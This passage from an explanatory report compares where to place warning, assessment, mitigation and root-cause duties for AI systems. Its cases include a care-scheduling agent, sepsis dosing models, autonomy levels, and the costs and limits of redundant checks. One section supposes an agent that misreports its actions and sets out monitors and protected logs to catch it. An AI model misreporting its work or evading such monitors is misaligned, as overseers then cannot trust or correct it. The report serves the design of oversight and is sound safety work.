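| Mitigation | The agent firm pauses deletions, and the care company restores the visit | The cloud provider supplies the backup | An automatic pause with the alert, and 15 minutes to restore the visit | The care company, which can revoke the agent's access without the agent firm's consent |
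| Root-cause analysis | The agent firm rebuilds and replays the run | All five keep their records, and the model developer keeps the same model version available | Records secured within 24 hours, first findings in 7 days, full report in 30 | An independent investigator named in the contracts, or the authorities if someone was seriously hurt |

The duty nurse makes the urgent decisions because they depend on what the patient needs, which none of the software suppliers knows. The agent firm does most of the technical work because it chose the model and the calendar tool and is the only company that deals with both. It should therefore also answer for testing the whole system.

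The two companies are most likely to disagree about when to let the agent delete bookings again. Suppose a day's pause leaves 20 real duplicates in the schedule, and each sends a nurse on a wasted trip that costs €40. The pause then costs €800. If another missed injection would cost €300,000, pausing is worthwhile if the chance of one that day exceeds about 0.27 per cent (800 / 300,000). The agent firm does not pay for a patient's stay in hospital unless someone sues it, so it should not have the final say.

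The agent firm also has an interest in blaming the calendar firm, so someone else settles disputes about the cause. All five companies are part of the system when its boundary includes the whole chain. Even the cloud provider would not be a neutral witness if its own backup had failed. An outside investigator needs a contractual right to every company's records, because any one of them could otherwise withhold evidence needed to find the cause.

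The care company is too small to get such terms directly from the model developer, but it can require the agent firm to keep its own copies of the model's inputs and outputs for 90 days, since the developer may delete its copies sooner. If the developer will not keep an old version available, the agent firm should choose a model it can run on its own servers, or accept that it may be unable to replay an accident. Small customers could also negotiate together. The AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office publish voluntary template terms for contracts with suppliers of high-risk systems, and other companies could copy these.

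The arrangement needs a test, because five companies can sign a table of deadlines without being able to meet them. Once a quarter, without warning its suppliers, the care company can have the agent delete a booking for an invented patient and time each step until the visit is back in the schedule. If the agent firm does not answer, the duty nurse should be able to revoke the agent's access and restore the booking without anyone's help.

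## Which arrangement suits which risk

The home-care company could share out the four tasks because it knew how soon a missed visit would harm a patient and who held which records. Other risks call for different arrangements, and six questions decide most of the choice:

1. How long is the time to harm? If it is seconds, warning and mitigation have to happen on the machine, because a message to a person would come too late. If it is months, an outside body can take part in the assessment.
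2. Can anyone measure the danger from outside the AI system? If so, a simple guard can act on the measurement without relying on the model. If not, part of the control has to be in the model.
3. Could the system itself be the source of the fault, or misreport it? The operator then needs records and a stop mechanism that the system cannot change.
4. Would many copies fail together? A second copy then gives no protection, and someone has to compare incidents across the whole fleet.
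5. Does the operator gain by staying silent? Outsiders then need a right to the evidence. Cruise, for example, left the dragging of the pedestrian out of its written report.
6. Can anyone undo the harm? If so, the system can act first and a person can check afterwards. If not, the check has to come before the action.

If harm can happen quickly, some positions for a safety mechanism are ruled out entirely, whereas the other factors only make a position better or worse. The factors can also conflict. If a danger develops in seconds and nothing outside the model can measure it, only a built-in mechanism can act, although it is the least independent kind. The operator may then have to slow the system down, narrow its task or not use it at all.

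### The York hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers have long ranked the ways of controlling a hazard, and their first choice is to remove it. A drone that flies only over empty fields is very unlikely to fall on anyone, but it cannot deliver to most houses. For hazards that remain, McDermid and colleagues, a group led from the University of York, rank an autonomous system's controls by position:

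- External control comes first. A device outside the AI component measures the danger and overrides the AI, as the delivery drone's height guard does.
- Human control comes second. A person watches the system and steps in.
- Built-in control comes last. The designers change the model itself, for instance by penalising dangerous choices during training.

External control can suit a risk that instruments can detect, such as a drone stalling, which happens when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A separate controller can use the drone's measured speed and angle to lower the nose in time, whatever the AI commands. The controller still needs reliable sensors, which MCAS, the automatic nose-lowering system on the Boeing 737 MAX, lacked.

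McDermid and colleagues' contrasting case is a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors often give these patients vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. No instrument can measure whether a dose is wrong for a particular patient, and the error may become visible only after it has done harm. The researchers therefore place the control in the model.

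One hazard is a sudden change of dose. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) explains that such changes can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and that a model that considers only the patient's current state may order many of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), part of York's work on this problem, changes the model's design to avoid these jumps. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) keeps the model close to situations found in real patients' records and adds limits on vital signs. Its guard learns from the same kind of records as the model, so both may be unreliable for patients whom the records barely cover.

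The two cases differ less than they seem to, because a sudden change of dose is easy to measure from outside. An infusion pump can block a large jump just by comparing the new dose with the old one. But it cannot detect that the patient's blood pressure has collapsed and a large increase is necessary, or that a steady dose was wrong from the start.

Some consequences can also be measured. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks blood pressure, oxygen, urine output and lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues get too little blood. It treats a lactate level of 2 millimoles per litre or more as a danger sign. By then the tissues may already be short of blood, so this warning comes late. A hospital therefore needs both built-in control over the choice of dose and an external guard against extremes.

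McDermid and colleagues themselves question whether human control should rank above built-in control. This doubt is reasonable because a person supervising a dosing model may be no better at recognising a wrong dose than an external guard. The safety driver in Tempe failed at an easier task. Human control should rank higher only if the person has information that the model lacks and enough time to use it, as a doctor who can examine the patient may.

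*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses almost the reverse order, ranking changes to a model's training data first, then changes to the model, then safeguards in the surrounding system, and finally measures across society. This follows an industrial rule that puts safe design before guards and guards before warnings to users. The two rankings suit different dangers. When an instrument can measure the danger, as with a stall, an external guard is easier to verify than a change to the model. No instrument can measure whether a conversation will help someone build a weapon, so removing the dangerous knowledge from the training data may be the better first step, if developers can show that the model has not acquired it another way.

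### Ghanem's criteria and autonomy levels

Ghanem starts from the action rather than the hazard, and asks how much a machine may do without a person's approval. The scheme covers software security and uses five criteria:

- consequence, or how severe the harm is if the action is wrong
- reversibility, or how quickly someone can undo the action
- time-criticality, or whether the decision must come before a competent person could review it
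- verifiability, or whether a check independent of the model exists
- adversarial exposure, or whether an attacker can influence the action's inputs, or the action changes the models and checks themselves.

The answers set the highest level of autonomy that an action may have.

| Level | What the machine may do | Main conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Supply information while a person acts | Always allowed | A person changes a setting by hand |
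| L1 | Propose an action, which a person decides on and carries out | No independent check, and severe consequences or high exposure to attackers | Interpreting odd behaviour in a control system |
| L2 | Act after a person approves | Severe or irreversible consequences, and time for a review | Merging code that controls who can log in |
| L3 | Act within limits that a person set earlier | No time for a review, and an action that is reversible or has an independent check | Blocking a suspicious source for a fixed period |
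| L4 | Act alone | Low consequence, quick automatic undo, an independent check and low exposure | Removing duplicate security alerts |

An action that meets all but one of the conditions for L4 may also run at L3. At any level, people must decide on changes to the specification, the limits and the models. Ghanem distinguishes three human roles: an operator approves individual actions, a supervisor watches and can halt the machine, and an accountable owner sets the limits and answers for the results.

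The limits solve the problem of speed by having a human decide in advance. If an action falls outside them and cannot wait for approval, the machine is not allowed to take it. Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion and describes actions within the limits as reversible. But the rule for L3 also allows an irreversible action if it is urgent and has an independent check. Physical systems often need that exception. For example, a car has to brake without approval, and braking cannot be undone. Ghanem accepts that physical systems need separate treatment.

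Ghanem also predicts that, when there are many actions, checking a sample afterwards will catch more errors than requiring approval for every action. This is doubtful if the sample is random. Suppose a reviewer has an hour a day for 1,000 actions. Reviewing them all for approval leaves 3.6 seconds for each, while auditing 20 leaves three minutes for each. Even if the audit catches 90 per cent of the errors in its sample, it finds only about 1.8 per cent of all errors, so hurried approval would do worse only if it caught even fewer. Sampling makes sense if the limits already prevent most of the harm and the audit is meant to reveal where those limits are wrong.

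Both schemes rank checks that do not depend on the learned model highest, and neither relies on a person being reliable. They differ most when no such check exists. For the sepsis model, McDermid and colleagues build the control into the model. Ghanem's rule would assign L1, where the model advises and a doctor decides, because the consequences are severe and nobody can verify the dose independently. A hospital should do both, since the doctor may not recognise a wrong dose and the built-in control may have the same gaps as the model.

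### Six risks and their arrangements

A car with a failing radar may have only seconds before it hits something, so warning, assessment and mitigation all have to happen on board. A self-test detects a dead sensor, and a separate computer compares the radar with the cameras to detect a sensor that still works but gives wrong readings. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* advises against automatically averaging sensors that disagree. If the radar puts an obstacle 20 metres ahead and the cameras put it at 60, the average is 40. A car that needs 19 metres to stop would then seem to have 21 metres to spare, when it may have only 1. The computer should act on the more dangerous reading and slow the car without waiting to find out which sensor is at fault. The manufacturer's engineers can find the cause later, and an outside investigator should lead if the fault injured someone.

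The first warning has to be partly built into a drug-dosing model, because only its designers can make it flag patients unlike those it was trained on. A clinician then assesses the recommended dose using information from the bedside. The pump's fixed limits and the clinician's adjustments reduce harm. The hospital and the developer look for the cause of a wrong dose, but a regulator should collect cases from many hospitals, since each may have too few to notice a pattern.

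An agent that may misreport its actions should not be the only source of evidence for any of the tasks. A separate monitor compares the agent's reports with logs the agent cannot alter, and a person or a model of a different lineage judges any mismatch. The company's staff can revoke the agent's passwords, and the agent should need approval before it deletes or sends anything. Outside investigators should investigate the cause of serious cases, because the company may prefer a harmless explanation.

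Drift in a lending model causes harm over months, perhaps without any single decision looking wrong. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) mapped 262 papers relevant to validating AI agents and found that only 14 dealt mainly with whether behaviour stays acceptable over time. Suppose the approval rate in one district falls by half a percentage point a month, from 60 to 54 per cent in a year. An alarm set for a 2-point fall never sounds if it compares each month with the one before, but it sounds in the fourth month if it compares each month with the original rate. The lender can therefore detect the drift from its own statistics. Its audit department should assess the drift, but regular outside review is also needed because the lender may profit from the drift and never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The lender can return to an earlier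 model and reopen rejected applications while its analysts look for the cause. If the drift may have been discriminatory, a regulator should check their findings.

When a whole fleet shares a fault, one machine's record may contain almost no evidence of it. Suppose the fault occurs once in 5,000 flight hours. It would occur about once in seven years in a drone that flies two hours a day, but every two and a half days in a fleet of 1,000. The company therefore has to combine the reports, and its safety team makes the first assessment before the aviation authority reviews it. Each drone needs a guard of a different design, and both the company and the authority need the power to limit the fleet. An independent investigator should establish the cause, because a mistaken repair would go into every drone.

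In a cascade across providers, the company closest to the possible harm should give the warning and assess it, as the home-care company's duty nurse does. But each provider must be able to limit its own part without waiting for the others to agree. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that designers specify in advance what a system may still do when a service it depends on fails or becomes untrustworthy. For example, an agent could lose permission to delete bookings as soon as the calendar tool's format changes. Afterwards, an outside investigator has to compare the providers' records, because each may blame another.

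| Risk | Warning | Assessment | Mitigation | Root-cause analysis | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing vehicle sensor | Built-in self-test and separate comparison on board | In-house, by a separate computer on board | In-house fallback on board | In-house, or outside after an injury | Only seconds to act |
| Drug-dosing model | Built-in, with in-house limits | In-house, by a clinician | In-house, by the pump and the clinician | In-house, with a regulator collecting cases | Danger only partly measurable |
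| Agent that may misreport | In-house monitor with protected logs | In-house, by a person or unrelated model | In-house, by revoking access | Outside for serious cases | System may hide the fault |
| Drift in lending | In-house statistics | In-house audit with outside review | In-house return to an earlier model | In-house, with a regulator if bias is possible | Slow harm, and lender may gain |
| Fault shared by a fleet | In-house comparison across the fleet | In-house, then outside | In-house guards, and fleet limits from either side | Outside | Copies fail together |
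| Cascade across providers | In-house, at the company closest to the harm | The same company | Each provider limits its own part | Outside | No provider has all the records |

### What a second check of each dose is worth

Suppose the hospital with the dosing model already has these safeguards and is considering also having a second clinician check each dose. The model makes 20,000 recommendations a year, and 20 dangerous doses get past the existing safeguards. Each of those doses costs an average of $20,000 in extra treatment and injury, or $400,000 a year in total.

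*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) reports on 5,140 observed doses at a children's hospital, where a double-check took nurses 6.4 minutes on average. At that rate, checking 20,000 doses would take about 2,133 hours and, at $60 an hour, cost $128,000. The check therefore pays for itself if it catches at least 32 per cent of the dangerous doses ($128,000 / $400,000).

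Whether a second check catches errors depends heavily on its independence. The children's hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, but nurses did it independently for only 36. In 92.5 per cent of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Double-checking these doses was not associated with significantly fewer errors. Where double-checking was optional, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for doses that nurses chose to double-check. Neither result establishes how well independent checks work, because so few of the required checks were independent and nurses chose which doses received the optional ones.

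The table assumes that an independent check catches half of the dangerous doses it covers and a check influenced by the first clinician catches a tenth. It also assumes that the riskiest tenth of recommendations, such as large dose changes, contains 12 of the 20 dangerous ones.

| Second check | Cost a year | Dangerous doses caught | Harm averted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every dose, not independent | $128,000 | 2 | $40,000 | −$88,000 |
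| Every dose, independent | $128,000 | 10 | $200,000 | $72,000 |
| Riskiest tenth, independent | $12,800 | 6 | $120,000 | $107,200 |

Checking every dose independently is worthwhile compared with no second check, but checking only the riskiest tenth is better value. Extending the check to the other 18,000 doses would cost $115,200 and catch four more dangerous doses, or $28,800 for each. The hospital should extend the check only if it values the average harm from a dangerous dose at more than $28,800, which it might if some of the errors could be fatal.

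Independent checks may also take longer than 6.4 minutes, because nearly all the checks in the children's hospital were the quicker kind. If they took twice as long, checking every dose would lose $56,000 a year, while checking the riskiest tenth would still gain $94,400. A patient whose blood pressure is collapsing cannot wait for a check, so the first clinician could start a dose within a range the hospital approved in advance, and the second could check it while the drug is running.

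### Whether more layers are always safer

A cautious operator might reject these distinctions and put every mechanism in every position. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate the appeal with ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincide.

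In a theoretical analysis, Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of their weaknesses. They recommended that researchers often favour a method that fails in different conditions from the others over one that fails less often, and keep some methods in reserve in case conditions change.

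Adding layers of protection can also make a system less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) lists Sagan's three reasons in *How a System Backfires*: a common-mode error can defeat all the guards, guards may leave the work to one another, and an organisation that feels protected may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported two of these reasons.

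Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how much each new guard weakens the others. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by a fixed factor, such as 0.85 or 0.95. The table applies these assumptions to people who check the same item, and counts a check as successful if at least one person finds the error.

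| Number of checkers | Each addition takes off 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second checker helps under all three assumptions, but a fifth is useless or harmful under two of them. Bunn noted that no public data showed which curve was right, and recommended using mock attacks to find out. A program's checks do not get worse because another program is also checking, so the curves apply to the people in a safety arrangement. Those people may still become less careful as more software is added around them.

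Hospitals provide some evidence of this. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, review 14 studies and warn that a second check can shift responsibility between the two nurses, so that each pays less attention. They also cite a concern that junior nurses hesitate to question a senior colleague. They recommend requiring independent checks in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them.

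Other findings support more checking. In a clinical audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, errors were less likely to be harmful if there had been a double-check. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, seems to contradict the advice to concentrate on high-risk drugs. Units that double-checked only the preparation of those drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. But units with no double-check did not report this many errors significantly more often than units that double-checked all drugs. Some units may therefore have introduced selective checks because they already had many errors, or may have recorded their errors more carefully.

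Automatic layers add faults of their own. If each guard on a drone wrongly forces a landing once in 1,000 flights, and one in 1,000 forced landings injures someone, each guard causes one injury per million flights. A fifth guard is worth adding only if it prevents more than one injury per million flights that the other four would have missed.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, considers such pitfalls overemphasised and divides related failures into two types with different remedies. In a cascading failure, one part's fault disables another, as when a new guard overloads the drone's power supply and shuts off the old guard. Engineers can prevent this by giving each guard its own power supply. In a common-cause failure, something external disables both parts, as when frost covers two cameras, and the remedy is to replace one camera with a different kind of sensor.

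Before buying another layer, an operator should name a failure that the existing layers miss, plant examples of it and measure how many the new layer catches. It should then repeat the test with the whole arrangement running, because staff may check less carefully once they know about the new layer. One named person should remain responsible for the decision at each step, however many others have checked it.
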